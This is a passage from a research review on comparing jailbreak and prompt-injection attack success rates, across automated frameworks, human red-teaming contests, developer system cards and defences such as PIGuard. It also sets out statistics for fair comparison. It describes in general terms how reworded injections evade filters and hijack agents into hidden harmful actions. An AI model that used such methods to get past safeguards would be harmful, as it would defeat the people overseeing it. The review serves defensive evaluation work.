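| Prompt Sandwiching | 25.5% | 27.5% | 17.1% | 16.3% |
| PromptGuard | 31.2% | 57.5% | 10.3% | 27.9% |
| PIGuard | 5.7% | 50.0% | 3.3% | 33.8% |
| DataSentinel | 33.6% | 50.0% | 23.4% | 27.9% |
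| MELON | 6.0% | 30.0% | 3.9% | 20.8% |
| MetaSecAlign | 4.5% | 25.0% | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Mean of the seven defences | 21.7% | 41.8% | 12.9% | 23.9% |

He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases. The adaptive attacks were too expensive to run on that many, so they used 40 cases on which at least one simple fixed attack had succeeded against the undefended model. This choice favours the adaptive attacks. Each success among 40 cases also adds 2.5 percentage points, so the rates are noisy, and taking the best of six pushes the adaptive figure up further. The published results do not include a test of the fixed attacks on the same 40 cases, which would have shown how much the selection matters.

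The undefended model can serve as a rough control. Its average rate barely changed between the two set-ups, from 33.3 to 32.1 per cent, so the new cases and attacks together did not make success more likely in general. PIGuard's average rate rose from 3.3 to 33.8 per cent. Its protection therefore disappeared almost completely, which the choice of cases is unlikely to explain. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching show no such change on average. On Llama-3.1-8B, PIGuard's average likewise rose from 2.5 to 18.8 per cent, while the undefended model's rose only from 13.5 to 14.2 per cent.

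Fixed attacks thus exaggerated the strength of some defences far more than others. Filters such as PIGuard learn to recognise known injections, and a reworded injection can get past them. Spotlighting looked weak even under fixed attacks, because one of the newer ones succeeded 45.7 per cent of the time. Nasr and colleagues measured a rate as low as 1 per cent for the same defence with AgentDojo's fixed attacks. The two teams used different models, but the contrast shows how much the measured success rate can depend on which fixed attacks a tester includes.

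More interaction with the target doesn't always produce a higher success rate, either. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) compares single-message attacks with attacks spread over a conversation. The gap in success rates ranged from about 35 points in one direction on Amazon's Nova Lite to 55 points in the other on Gemini 3 Pro.

### A government test with new attacks

In January 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which describes a test that separates the effect of an attack's age from that of the number of attempts. CAISI staff and red teamers at the UK AI Security Institute attacked an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They developed new injections on a random part of AgentDojo's office tasks and tested them on the rest. The benchmark's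 strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time, and the strongest new one 81 per cent.

People developed these attacks specifically for this model, so the 70-point gap doesn't measure what automation adds. Repeated attempts don't explain the gap either. CAISI examined their effect separately on five injected tasks, where the average success rate was 57 per cent with one attempt and 80 per cent with 25 attempts. The rate stayed well below 100 per cent because some tasks were much harder than others.

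The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments without being adapted to them. Once finished, they were fixed attacks too. Their advantage was that the red teamers had written them with access to the current model, while the benchmark's attacks were written before that model was released.

### Developers' reports by number of attempts

Anthropic's recent reports include results from both a fixed attack set and an adaptive attacker, and they give the number of attempts for each. The July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 covers a fixed set of 1,130 prompt injections. The security company Gray Swan collected these from a public competition and kept attacks that worked on several models. For the adaptive test, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker also from Gray Swan, which made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. All the rates below are for models with extended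 reasoning on and no extra safeguards.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set, one attempt | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Fixed set, at least one success in 15 attempts | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Shade, share of attempts | 7.03% | 0.56% |
| Shade, scenarios with at least one success in 200 attempts | 23 of 40 (58%) | 13 of 40 (33%) |

When both rates count single attempts, the adaptive attack succeeds about three times as often as the fixed one against Opus 5, and about 14 times as often against Opus 4.8. The lowest and highest rates for Opus 5, 0.2 and 33 per cent, differ by a factor of about 160, but they don't both count single attempts. The two tests use different scenarios, and the fixed set also covers tasks other than coding, so even the single-attempt ratios are only a rough guide to the adaptive attacker's advantage.

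The counting rule also affects the apparent progress between models. Shade's share of successful attempts fell by a factor of more than 12 from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, but the number of scenarios it broke fell by less than half. Similar attempt rates against the same model can also come from very different patterns of success. In a separate test on 14 computer-use scenarios, Shade succeeded on 0.54 per cent of its attempts against Opus 5, almost the same rate as in coding. All of those successes came from a single scenario, whereas the coding successes were spread over 13.

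Anthropic did not fully adapt Shade to Opus 5 for the coding test. It trained Shade on the same scenarios with earlier models and then transferred it to the newer ones. Some of the improvement since Opus 4.8 may therefore have come from Shade being less well matched to Opus 5. Anthropic doesn't mention such a transfer in its account of the computer-use test, where the rate fell by about as much, from 7.14 to 0.54 per cent. A poor match is therefore less likely to be the main explanation.

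Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reported results on a larger version of Gray Swan's fixed set, with nine more scenarios and about 670 new attacks. The attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from 0.2 to 0.4 per cent at one attempt and from 2.0 to 4.8 per cent at 15. If each attack counts equally and the old ones still worked as often as before, the new ones must have succeeded in about 0.7 per cent of single attempts, although rounding means the figure could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.0 per cent.

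The test conditions also changed, so newer attacks may not explain the whole increase. Some safety classifiers now had to stay on, and when one blocked a request, Opus 4.8 could answer in place of the newer model. This happened in 23 per cent of the runs for Fable 5.1. The published rate of 1.0 per cent at 15 attempts therefore describes the two models together. It is also based on only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs.

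In this injection test, the attack success rate at 15 attempts fell from 6.5 per cent for Fable 5 to 1.0 per cent for Fable 5.1. In Franco's jailbreak campaign, Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5 under the two attacks that both models faced. The change of attacking model may partly explain this, but resisting hidden instructions and refusing harmful requests are separate abilities, and a developer can improve one without the other.

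Other organisations report different measures. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, published a draft jailbreak benchmark, version 0.5, that measures the "Resilience Gap", the difference between a system's ordinary safety score and its score under publicly known jailbreaks. Both scores come from fixed prompts, so the gap doesn't show how the system would fare against new attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, instead estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably. Estimating cost avoids the need to set a single number of attempts for every model.

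### Why fixed sets lose force

Nasr and colleagues note that the fixed prompts in reused test sets worked against some earlier model when they were published. Developers can then train newer models on those prompts or similar ones, so a lower success rate may mean either that the new model is safer in general or only that it resists these particular attacks.

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to resist a handful of fixed injection templates and then tested it on other attacks. Five fixed attacks that were not in the training data succeeded 26.0 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33.3 per cent against the untrained model. An adaptive genetic search succeeded 50.0 per cent of the time, compared with 57.5 per cent. Training on a more varied collection of generated attacks lowered the two rates to 4.2 and 17.5 per cent. Learning a few known attacks therefore gave little protection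 against others, while broader training gave much more. The adaptive test had only 40 cases, so the difference between 57.5 and 50.0 per cent amounts to three successes.

The decline can be quick. 0DIN, a company, maintains a catalogue of known jailbreaks. Its *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* reports that 130 of them worked against Opus 4.7, 91 against Opus 4.8 and 11 against Fable 5. The Fable 5 figure is a minimum because 0DIN lost access to the model before finishing its tests. These are counts of working attacks, not success rates, but they suggest that Opus 4.8 was more vulnerable to stored attacks than Franco's 0.17 per cent implies. Franco used six well-known transformations, and a larger or less familiar collection can evidently still contain many attacks that work.

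A fixed set of public attacks can still find weaknesses, particularly in models whose developers have put less work into safety. MLCommons tested 39 models, and all of them scored worse under known jailbreaks than without them.

Once nearly every attack in a set fails, though, the set can no longer distinguish between good models. Anthropic stopped reporting an older Gray Swan benchmark because its models had scored at or near the best possible result for several releases. Gray Swan plans to hold new competitions and update its benchmark every quarter. According to Gray Swan's *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, AI companies receive the attacks on their own models and on open models to train their defences, and Gray Swan withholds the rest for future tests. This keeps the exact test prompts out of training, but not the techniques, because the attacks the companies receive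 come from the same competition.

A fixed set of attacks can also be harder on some models than on others from the day it is released. People in these competitions write their attacks against particular models, and Anthropic notes that those models usually do worse on the resulting benchmark. Anthropic therefore excludes these models from its comparison.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that worked on more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. Attacks collected from weak models will therefore tend to make a robust model look safer than attacks collected from similarly robust models would.

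## What records of human attackers show

Comparing human attackers with programs requires people to attack the same target live. If a framework achieves 90 per cent of goals and a set of stored human jailbreaks achieves 3 per cent, the result does not show that the program is the better attacker, because the people who wrote the jailbreaks took no part in the test. CAISI values red-teaming competitions partly because participants can look for new attacks on models that already resist the known ones.

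Several teams have published records of live human attacks since 2024. People did far better than programs in some of them and far worse in others.

### Paid red teamers against four defences

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), experienced red teamers attacked four defended versions of Llama 3 8B, with 240 HarmBench goals for each. A red teamer had up to 30 minutes per goal in a chat window, with no limit on the number of messages. If the attempt only partly succeeded, a second person started from scratch, and if a reviewer rejected a claimed success, another person tried, so a goal could get up to three people and 90 minutes. At least six people worked on each defence.

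The researchers also ran six automated attacks, including GCG and PAIR, all of which deliver the attack in a single message.

| Defence | People | Best automated attack | At least one of six automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

In their abstract, Li and colleagues report that human attackers had success rates above 70 per cent against defences with single-digit rates under automated attack. This is true of LAT and CYGNET, but the human rate was below 70 per cent against RR, and DERTA was already weak against automated attacks. The automated success rates of zero for CYGNET come from its developers' paper, which may have used a different system prompt, so Li and colleagues warn against comparing them directly with the human rate.

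Judge error does not explain the gap, because human successes were judged more strictly. A human success counted only if the red teamer, a reviewer and GPT-4o all accepted it, while an automated success needed only GPT-4o and one reviewer. GPT-4o rejected 6 to 12 per cent of the jailbreaks that people had approved.

A more serious problem is that about 92 per cent of the successful human attacks took more than one message. The published rates imply 685 human successes in 960 tests, so only about 57 successes, or 6 per cent of the tests, came from a single message. People could probably have done better in one message if asked, but the study cannot show how much of their advantage came from being human and how much from holding a conversation. Li and colleagues left out Crescendo, an automated attack that holds a conversation, because its code was not yet available. Crescendo later achieved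 about 90 per cent of HarmBench goals on an undefended Llama-3.1-8B.

Expertise and time also mattered. In a separate experiment, the red teamers tried to recover biosecurity knowledge that developers had removed from a model. They found the 30-minute limit too short, so the researchers lifted it and ended the experiment after 240 hours of work on 43 questions, an average of more than five hours per question. The red teamers succeeded on 51.2 per cent of the questions, while the six automated attacks combined succeeded on 25.6 per cent. Li and colleagues note that human red teaming costs orders of magnitude more than the automated attacks, and that a comparison at equal cost might give a different result.

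### Replaying what people wrote

Li and colleagues published 537 of the successful conversations, which contain 2,912 prompts. Their results imply about 707 successes in total, so they removed roughly a quarter because of sensitive material. The dataset contains only conversations that worked on the model they were written for, so readers cannot use it to recalculate the live success rates of 52 to 88 per cent.

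A tester who replays one of these conversations on another model sends the stored messages in order, so every message after the first replies to an answer that the new model never gave. The original red teamer would have noticed a refusal and tried a different approach, but a replay sends the next stored message regardless. A low success rate on replay therefore shows that the stored messages mostly fail on the new model, though the red teamers who wrote them might still succeed if they tried again.

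Prompt injections are easier to replay because each is a single piece of text. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Gray Swan contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and, in most scenarios, hide this from the user. The researchers replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model.

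| Target | Live, share of attempts | Live, scenarios broken at least once | Replay, share of stored attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 35% (13 of 37) | 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 100% (37 of 37) | 45% |

All of these are human success rates. The replay rate is higher than the live rate per attempt because the stored set contains only attacks that had worked on some model. The replay rate is lower than the share of scenarios broken because the contestants could keep trying until an attack worked.

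The replay rate also depends on which models the stored attacks were written against. People had written 44 of them against Opus 4.5, and at least half of those worked on it again. These repeat successes make up about a third of the roughly 67 successes against that model, and without the 44 attacks its replay rate would be at most about 1.7 per cent. The same 44 attacks succeeded 44 to 81 per cent of the time on the other models. None of the attacks written against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5.

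Stored human attacks can still succeed very often if they are recent and the tester allows several tries. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier Gray Swan contest, in which almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts. About 3.4 per cent of the attempts succeeded, enough to break every scenario on all 22 models. The researchers stored 4,700 of the attacks and replayed them on 19 models. With one stored attack per scenario, the models failed in 20 to 60 per cent of scenarios. With ten, most models failed in nearly all of them, including two that had not been in the contest.

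### Typing and scripting on Crucible

Crucible is a public platform run by Dreadnode, where users try to get a protected chatbot to reveal a secret string, either by typing into a chat window or by sending prompts from a script. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 Crucible challenges and found success rates of 69.5 per cent for automated approaches and 47.6 per cent for manual ones. Dheekonda and colleagues, also at Dreadnode, cite these rates as a reason to automate red teaming.

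The unit of analysis is all of one user's attempts at one challenge. Only 1.97 per cent of individual attempts succeeded. The published rates and averages imply the following counts.

| Approach | User–challenge pairs | Solved | Success rate | Attempts per pair | Attempts per solved pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual only | 6,280 | 2,992 | 47.6% | 8.0 | 17 |
| Any automation | 347 | 241 | 69.5% | 472.5 | 680 |

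Mulla and colleagues report averages of 8.0 manual and 472.5 automated attempts per session. That cannot be right, because 868 automated sessions with that average would contain almost twice as many attempts as the whole dataset. If the averages are per pair, they imply a total that matches the dataset's almost exactly. On that reading, automation solved a larger share of pairs but made 59 times as many attempts on each, and manual users needed far fewer attempts per solution.

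"Automated" also means something different here than it does for AutoRedTeamer or AgenticRed, because the comparison is between people who used a program and people who did not. In 187 of the 347 automated pairs, the user worked both by hand and with a script. These pairs had a success rate of 63.1 per cent, compared with 76.9 per cent for scripts alone.

The 22-point gap does not measure the effect of automation, because nobody assigned users to either group. People who can write an attack script are probably more skilled and more determined than the average visitor, and 41 per cent of all users never solved anything. The classification also ties automation to persistence, because Mulla and colleagues initially labelled sessions with ten or fewer requests as manual and those with more than 1,000 as automated. Someone who gave up after three messages would normally count as a manual failure.

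The use of automation varied by challenge, from 85 per cent of the pairs on one challenge to 1 per cent on several others. Reweighting the manual success rates to match the challenges on which people used automation gives about 48 per cent, so the mix of challenges explains little of the average gap. But reweighting cannot correct for when people turned to a script. Mulla and colleagues point out that someone who solves a challenge in five minutes has no reason to write a script. These quick solutions raise the manual rate. Users who get stuck and then write a script also raise it, because they take a hard case out of the manual group.

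The advantage also varied between challenges. Manual users had the higher success rate on five of the 30, and on two others no manual user succeeded. Most challenges had fewer than 20 automated pairs, so a different selection of challenges could easily have produced a different gap.

### A crowd against one search

When a challenge counts as solved if anyone in the group solved it, manual users on Crucible solved 28 of the 30 challenges and users with automation solved 29. The two groups look almost equally strong by this measure. Pooling attackers this way has the same effect as union coverage for attack variants, and it is central to the best-known comparison between people and an automated search.

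Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants and \$20,000 in prizes, using the AgentDojo tasks on which they had tested their search. The search succeeded on 20 of the 29 scenarios that the two tests shared (69 per cent), with up to 800 queries per scenario. At least one participant succeeded on each of the 29, so the human rate was 100 per cent.

The search ran once per scenario, while up to several hundred people worked on each scenario independently. If 200 people each had a 2 per cent chance of success, at least one would succeed 98 per cent of the time. More runs might also help the search a great deal. If every run had a 69 per cent chance on each scenario, at least one of three independent runs would succeed 97 per cent of the time, but if the search failed on the same nine scenarios every time, the success rate would stay at 69 per cent. Nasr and colleagues saw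 large differences between runs and expect that repeating the search would help significantly.

They also compared the search with each of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75 per cent, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than it. This is closer to comparing one attacker with another, but the participants' effort varied between scenarios, and three people who chose to attempt everything are a small and unusual sample.

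The human rate per submission is much less useful as a measure of skill. Against the MELON defence, it was below 3 per cent for all six models in the published results, although people eventually broke every scenario. On five of six models, the rate was higher with the PromptGuard filter than without it, rising from 9.3 to 23.8 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A filter that blocks suspicious text is unlikely to have made the agent easier to hijack. The prize rules may have contributed to the increase, because they rewarded the shortest successful prompt. Participants who had found a working attack had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions, and each one that worked would count as another success.

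### Newer attackers and the conflict between the records

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports the opposite result. OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios from the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe and ran its trained attacker on them. Against GPT-5.1, the trained attacker succeeded in 84 per cent of scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for human attackers.

Human attackers tested GPT-5.1 less thoroughly than the contest's size suggests. Dziemian and colleagues added the model only in the second wave, and it received fewer attempts than any other. Successes against several other models came faster after somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found an effective strategy and reused it. Only GPT-5.1 did not receive that many attempts. Participants could also switch freely between scenarios and models, whose names were hidden, so nobody had to work through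 every scenario against GPT-5.1. OpenAI does not say how many attempts GPT-Red made, and its training took as much computation as some of the company's largest post-training runs. Still, a 71-point gap is hard to attribute to effort alone, and it is good evidence that a specially trained attacker can find injections that a public contest missed.

| Record | People | Automation | What the rates compare |
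|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 52–88% | 0–68% | Up to three paid people per goal, and six attacks limited to one message |
| Mulla and colleagues | 47.6% | 69.5% | Individual users without and with scripts |
| Nasr and colleagues | 100% | 69% | A crowd, and one search per scenario |
| *GPT-Red* | 13% | 84% | A crowd with limited attempts, and a specially trained model |

In all of these records, most single human attempts fail, and repeated attempts, whether by one person or many, greatly raise the success rate. The records differ on whether people or programs do better, for several reasons. People did better when researchers pooled their results or let them hold a conversation, which the programs could not do. Programs did better when compared with individual users, many of whom soon gave up, or when a developer had invested heavily in the automated attacker.

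Automated attacks have also improved. In the 2024 study, the best of the six automated attacks succeeded on 5.4 per cent of goals against the RR defence, the method behind Circuit Breakers, while people succeeded on 51.7 per cent. A year later, Nasr and colleagues reached 100 per cent against the same method on HarmBench with an automated attacker that learned from its results. Better search alone does not explain the increase, because that attacker could also use the target's word probabilities, which the human red teamers never saw.

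People and programs also often receive different feedback and instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) finds that people's attacks are usually evaluated afterward, whereas agents receive evaluations during the attack and use them to guide it. Agents also need detailed descriptions of attack methods, while people can work out a strategy from the context. A program that gets a score after every attempt therefore has an advantage that the human success rate does not reflect, though a generic program lacks a person's understanding of the situation.

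No jailbreak contest from 2026 appears to have published results for people and a current automated attacker with equal budgets. Kahn (2026), *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Gray Swan relaunched its contest in October with \$300,000 in prizes. The closest evidence comes from ordinary hacking, where the target is software rather than a model's refusals. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) tested autonomous agents on the same fresh challenges as human teams in a live contest. The strongest agent cost \$96.32, and its score would have placed it second among the ten best teams. Advanced agents needed about a fifth of the teams' total running time. In Lin et al. (2026), *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, an agent called ARTEMIS matched the strongest professionals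 in the quality of its reports. Some versions cost \$18 an hour, compared with \$60 for a person, but agents reported more false findings.

In the hacking contest, some challenges that were hard for people were easy for agents, and vice versa. If the same is true of jailbreaks, a program and a person with equal success rates could be finding different weaknesses.

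## How to run and report a fair comparison

People and programs did not get equal attempts at the same goals in any of the records of human attackers. Readers usually can't correct for this mismatch using the published rates, so testers have to plan a fair comparison in advance. The recommendations of Chouldechova and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues, and Maple and colleagues fit together into one procedure. It begins with the claim the tester wants to make, because different claims need different designs.

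| Claim | What the tester varies | What stays the same | Suitable attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attack method is stronger than another | The attack | Target, goals, judge and attempt budget | Both methods, on every goal |
| One model is safer than another | The target | Goals, attack procedure, judge and attempt budget | A fixed set developed on neither model, or the same search run afresh on each |
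| A deployed system carries a certain risk | Nothing, since the aim is an absolute rate | The whole system, including its monitors | Those that likely attackers could use |

Results from testing a framework and a fixed attack set on HarmBench goals can support a claim about the two attacks, but they can't show how often a deployed chatbot will cause harm, because those goals aren't a sample of real misuse. Chouldechova and colleagues make a similar point about harm categories. If a list has easy questions in one category and hard ones in another, a difference in attack success rate (ASR) between the categories may reflect only the difficulty of the questions.

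### Goals, targets and attacks

Both attacks should get the same goals, and someone should first check each goal against a written policy, because harmless goals raise both rates and hide part of the difference between the attacks. Both attacks should also run against the same version of the target, with the same system prompt, sampling settings and maximum response length.

The tester then sets some goals aside for development. Mazeika and colleagues forbid tuning on HarmBench's test goals or on goals that mean the same thing. The rule should cover the fixed set too, because choosing the best of 20 templates on the test goals is also tuning.

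A framework has to query the target during the test, but its strategies, stored examples and settings should come from work on other models, as should the fixed attack set. If only one side's developers practised on the target, the result partly measures that practice.

Each side should list its whole attack pool, including any attacks that both sides use. AutoRedTeamer, for instance, outperformed a fixed prompt that was also in its own library. For attacks with several variants, Maple and colleagues ask for the success rate of every variant tested, the best and average rates, and the share of goals that at least one variant achieved. This stops a tester from comparing one side's best variant with the other side's average. It also takes little extra work, since anyone who reports a best variant must already have run the others.

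### Budgets, baselines and records

Success rates at several budgets, such as 1, 5, 20 and 100 responses per goal, show whether the ranking depends on the number of attempts. Multi-turn attacks need more than one limit. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five of them with the same limits on turns, retries, messages to the target and sampled strategies, and some lost much of their advantage when the limits were tight.

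A search should not stop working on a goal only because its own guiding judge scores a response as a success, since the final judge may reject that response. The simplest solution is to use the full budget on every goal and save all the responses. These responses also show the share of goals on which every attempt succeeds, which *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes as a measure of an attack's reliability.

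A report should list the resources used to develop the attacks alongside these rates, because replaying a finished attack can take little effort even when developing it took a lot. These resources include a framework's calls to the target and attacking models before the test, and the hours people spent writing a fixed set.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend a baseline of unaltered requests with the same settings and number of responses as the attack, so that the attack doesn't get credit for what repetition alone achieves. They also recommend a single-response baseline and a log of every prompt and response in order, including failed calls and retries. A goal that the framework stopped pursuing, or that a filter blocked, stays in the denominator as a failure. For server faults, the tester should instead decide before the test how many retries to allow.

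### The final judge

The judge that scores the final results should not be the one that guided the search, because the search can favor prompts that exploit that judge's mistakes. Mazeika and colleagues screen judges with three kinds of tricky text: answers that refuse and then comply, random harmless paragraphs, and answers to a different harmful request.

Even if a judge passes that screen, its error rates in a particular test remain unknown, so people need to label a sample of responses from each attack on each target, preferably without knowing which attack produced them. The sample has to include responses the judge rejected, or the tester cannot tell how many real successes the judge missed.

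The error rates must also use the same unit as the ASR. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines judges of AI agents that handle transactions, warns against correcting a rate for one unit with error rates measured on another. If the ASR counts goals achieved in 20 responses, people have to check the judge's verdicts on whole goals, not only on single responses.

### An invented example

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a framework is stronger than a fixed set of 20 human-written templates (all numbers in this example are invented). The tester runs both attacks on the same model and the same 200 goals, with 20 responses per goal for each attack. The framework revises its prompt after each response, while the fixed set uses each template once, in an order chosen on development goals. As a baseline, the tester sends each plain request 20 times.

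To measure the judge's errors, people read all the responses to another 100 goals. They find that the framework achieved 50 of them. The judge correctly counted 45 of these as successes, a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.90, and wrongly counted 15 of the other 50, a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.30. The fixed set achieved 30 goals. The judge correctly counted 27 of these and wrongly counted 7 of the other 70. The one-shot rows below use error rates for single responses, where the FPRs are lower because the judge scores only one response per goal.

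The last column is (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR), the correction for judge error derived earlier.

| Test | Measured ASR | TPR | FPR | Corrected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework, one response | 26 of 200 (13%) | 0.85 | 0.05 | 10% |
| Fixed set, one response | 22 of 200 (11%) | 0.92 | 0.02 | 10% |
| Plain request, one response | 4 of 200 (2%) | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0% |
| Framework, best of 20 | 120 of 200 (60%) | 0.90 | 0.30 | 50% |
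| Fixed set, best of 20 | 68 of 200 (34%) | 0.90 | 0.10 | 30% |
| Plain request, best of 20 | 36 of 200 (18%) | 0.90 | 0.10 | 10% |

After correction, the two attacks are equally strong with one response. With 20 responses, the framework leads by 20 points, down from the measured 26, and both attacks beat plain repetition. If the tester had measured the judge's error rates only on the fixed set and applied them to both attacks, the framework's corrected rate would have been 62.5 per cent and its lead 32.5 points. The human check therefore has to cover each attack separately.

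### How certain the difference is

Because both attacks faced the same goals, the tester can compare them goal by goal. Suppose that, with 20 responses, the judge credited both attacks on 56 goals, only the framework on 64, only the fixed set on 12, and neither on 68. The goals on which the attacks differ determine the result. If *b* is the number that only the framework achieved, *c* the number that only the fixed set achieved, and *n* the number of goals, the measured difference is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, or 26 points. Its standard error is

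SE = √[(*b* + *c*) − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*] / *n*

This comes to 4.0 points, so the 95 per cent interval runs from 18 to 34 points. An unpaired calculation, which ignores that the goals were the same, gives 17 to 35. Pairing narrows the interval because a goal that is hard for one attack is often hard for the other. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) uses this formula to compare language models before and after training, and reports paired standard errors between 18 and 91 per cent of the unpaired ones.

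Such formulas are approximations for large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against relying on them with fewer than a few hundred test items, so 200 goals is borderline. For smaller samples, it recommends a Bayesian paired method.

The interval of 18 to 34 points is for the judge's verdicts, not for real successes. The corrected rates are less certain because they also depend on the 100 goals that people labelled. For a single corrected rate α, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the variance, which is the square of the standard error, as

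[ASR(1 − ASR)/*n* + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/*m*₀ + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/*m*₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

Here *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of labelled failures and successes. The first term comes from the test goals and the other two from the human labels. The framework's standard error is 8.7 points. Extending the calculation to the paired difference gives an interval of about 1 to 39 points around the corrected lead of 20. The framework is probably stronger, but its lead could be tiny or very large.

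More than half of that variance comes from the human labels. Labelling 400 goals instead of 100 would narrow the interval to about 6 to 34 points. Using 800 test goals instead of 200 would require no extra human reading, but would narrow the interval only to about 4 to 36 points.

A tester can also obtain the interval by resampling, which avoids much of the algebra. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) resamples whole papers to obtain an interval for a judge-corrected rate in a study of scientific reviews. In a jailbreak test, the tester would draw 200 goals at random with replacement, keeping both attacks' results for each goal together. They would then redraw the judge's error rates from the labelled sample, recalculate the corrected difference and repeat the whole process 10,000 times. The interval spans the middle 95 per cent of the results.

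### Why 4,000 responses are not 4,000 samples

Each attack in the example produced 4,000 responses, 20 for each of 200 goals, but responses to the same goal share its difficulty. Suppose 10 per cent of the responses succeed. If they were independent samples, the margin of error would be 0.9 points. If every goal either always succeeded or always failed, they would be only as informative as 200 samples, and the margin would be 4.2 points. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes clustered standard errors, which estimate the true margin by measuring how similar the results within each group are. Near-duplicate goals also need to be grouped together.

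Neither clustering nor resampling covers the variation between complete runs, so Nguyen and colleagues recommend repeating the whole run.

### When the correction is unstable

The correction is unstable when TPR and FPR are close, and it can produce impossible values. If the judge in the example had marked plain requests as successful on only 16 of the 200 goals, the corrected rate would have been −2.5 per cent. That result is compatible with a true rate of zero or a small positive rate.

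*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives an example from biology questions in which Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. On the judge's raw verdicts, Gemma scored 12.7 points lower than Qwen. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge's TPR − FPR was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty but made the interval too wide to be useful.

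PPI++, an alternative that gives more weight to the human labels when the judge is weak, put the right model ahead but estimated its lead at about 15 points. When a judge is this poor, it is best to replace it or have people label more answers. Near-ties need caution even with a better judge. In mathematics, the shared correction showed a clear difference between the two models even though they were almost equally accurate.

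### Reading two published rates

Most readers have only two percentages from two papers. Some missing details make a comparison impossible, while others still allow a range.

| What is missing | What a reader can still work out |
|---|---|
| The goals, target version or definition of success | Nothing about which attack is stronger |
| Whether the rate counts attempts or goals | Nothing, unless the paper gives enough counts to tell |
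| The rate per attempt, when a paper gives only a best-of-50 rate of 90% | Between 1.8% and 90% |
| The share of goals that any of three templates achieved, when their separate rates are 19, 17 and 24% | Between 24% and 60% |
| Results for unfinished goals | Between the rate if they all failed and the rate if they all succeeded |
| The judge's exact error rates, when the measured ASR is 60%, the FPR is at most 0.30 and the TPR at least 0.80 | A true rate between 43% and 75% |
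| Which goals each attack achieved | An unpaired comparison |

Maple and colleagues measured the three template rates for one round of PAIR on Mistral-7B, where the true share was 48 per cent. Some ranges are too wide to be very useful. For example, PAIR achieved 177 goals on Fable 5 before a software fault stopped the campaign, so its rate on all 7,826 goals could be anywhere from 2.3 to 54 per cent.

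Readers can't tell from a familiar label such as "Top-1" how a success rate was calculated. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one paper uses "Top-1" to mean the success rate of the single best template, while another allows a different attack for each goal.

When only total rates are public, *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers unpaired tests. If both papers used the same goals, a reader can sometimes do better by considering every possible overlap between the goals the two attacks achieved. In the invented example, with rates of 60 and 34 per cent on the same 200 goals, the interval for the measured difference would be no wider than 13 to 39 points, whatever the overlap.

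Sometimes a reader can conclude only that a failure exists, and even that requires a harmful response that someone has read and, ideally, reproduced. A low ASR from an unchecked judge isn't enough, because every recorded success could be a false positive. A rate of zero from such a judge doesn't show that the model is safe either. *Catching One in Five* points out that, without human labels, a zero rate sets no upper limit on the true rate, since the judge may have missed every success.

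Under these rules, AgenticRed's rate for GPT-5.1 indicates only that a search could break the model, and OpenAI's rate indicates only that most known jailbreaks in its test failed. The difference between the two rates does not estimate the advantage of automation.

### The dispute over equal budgets

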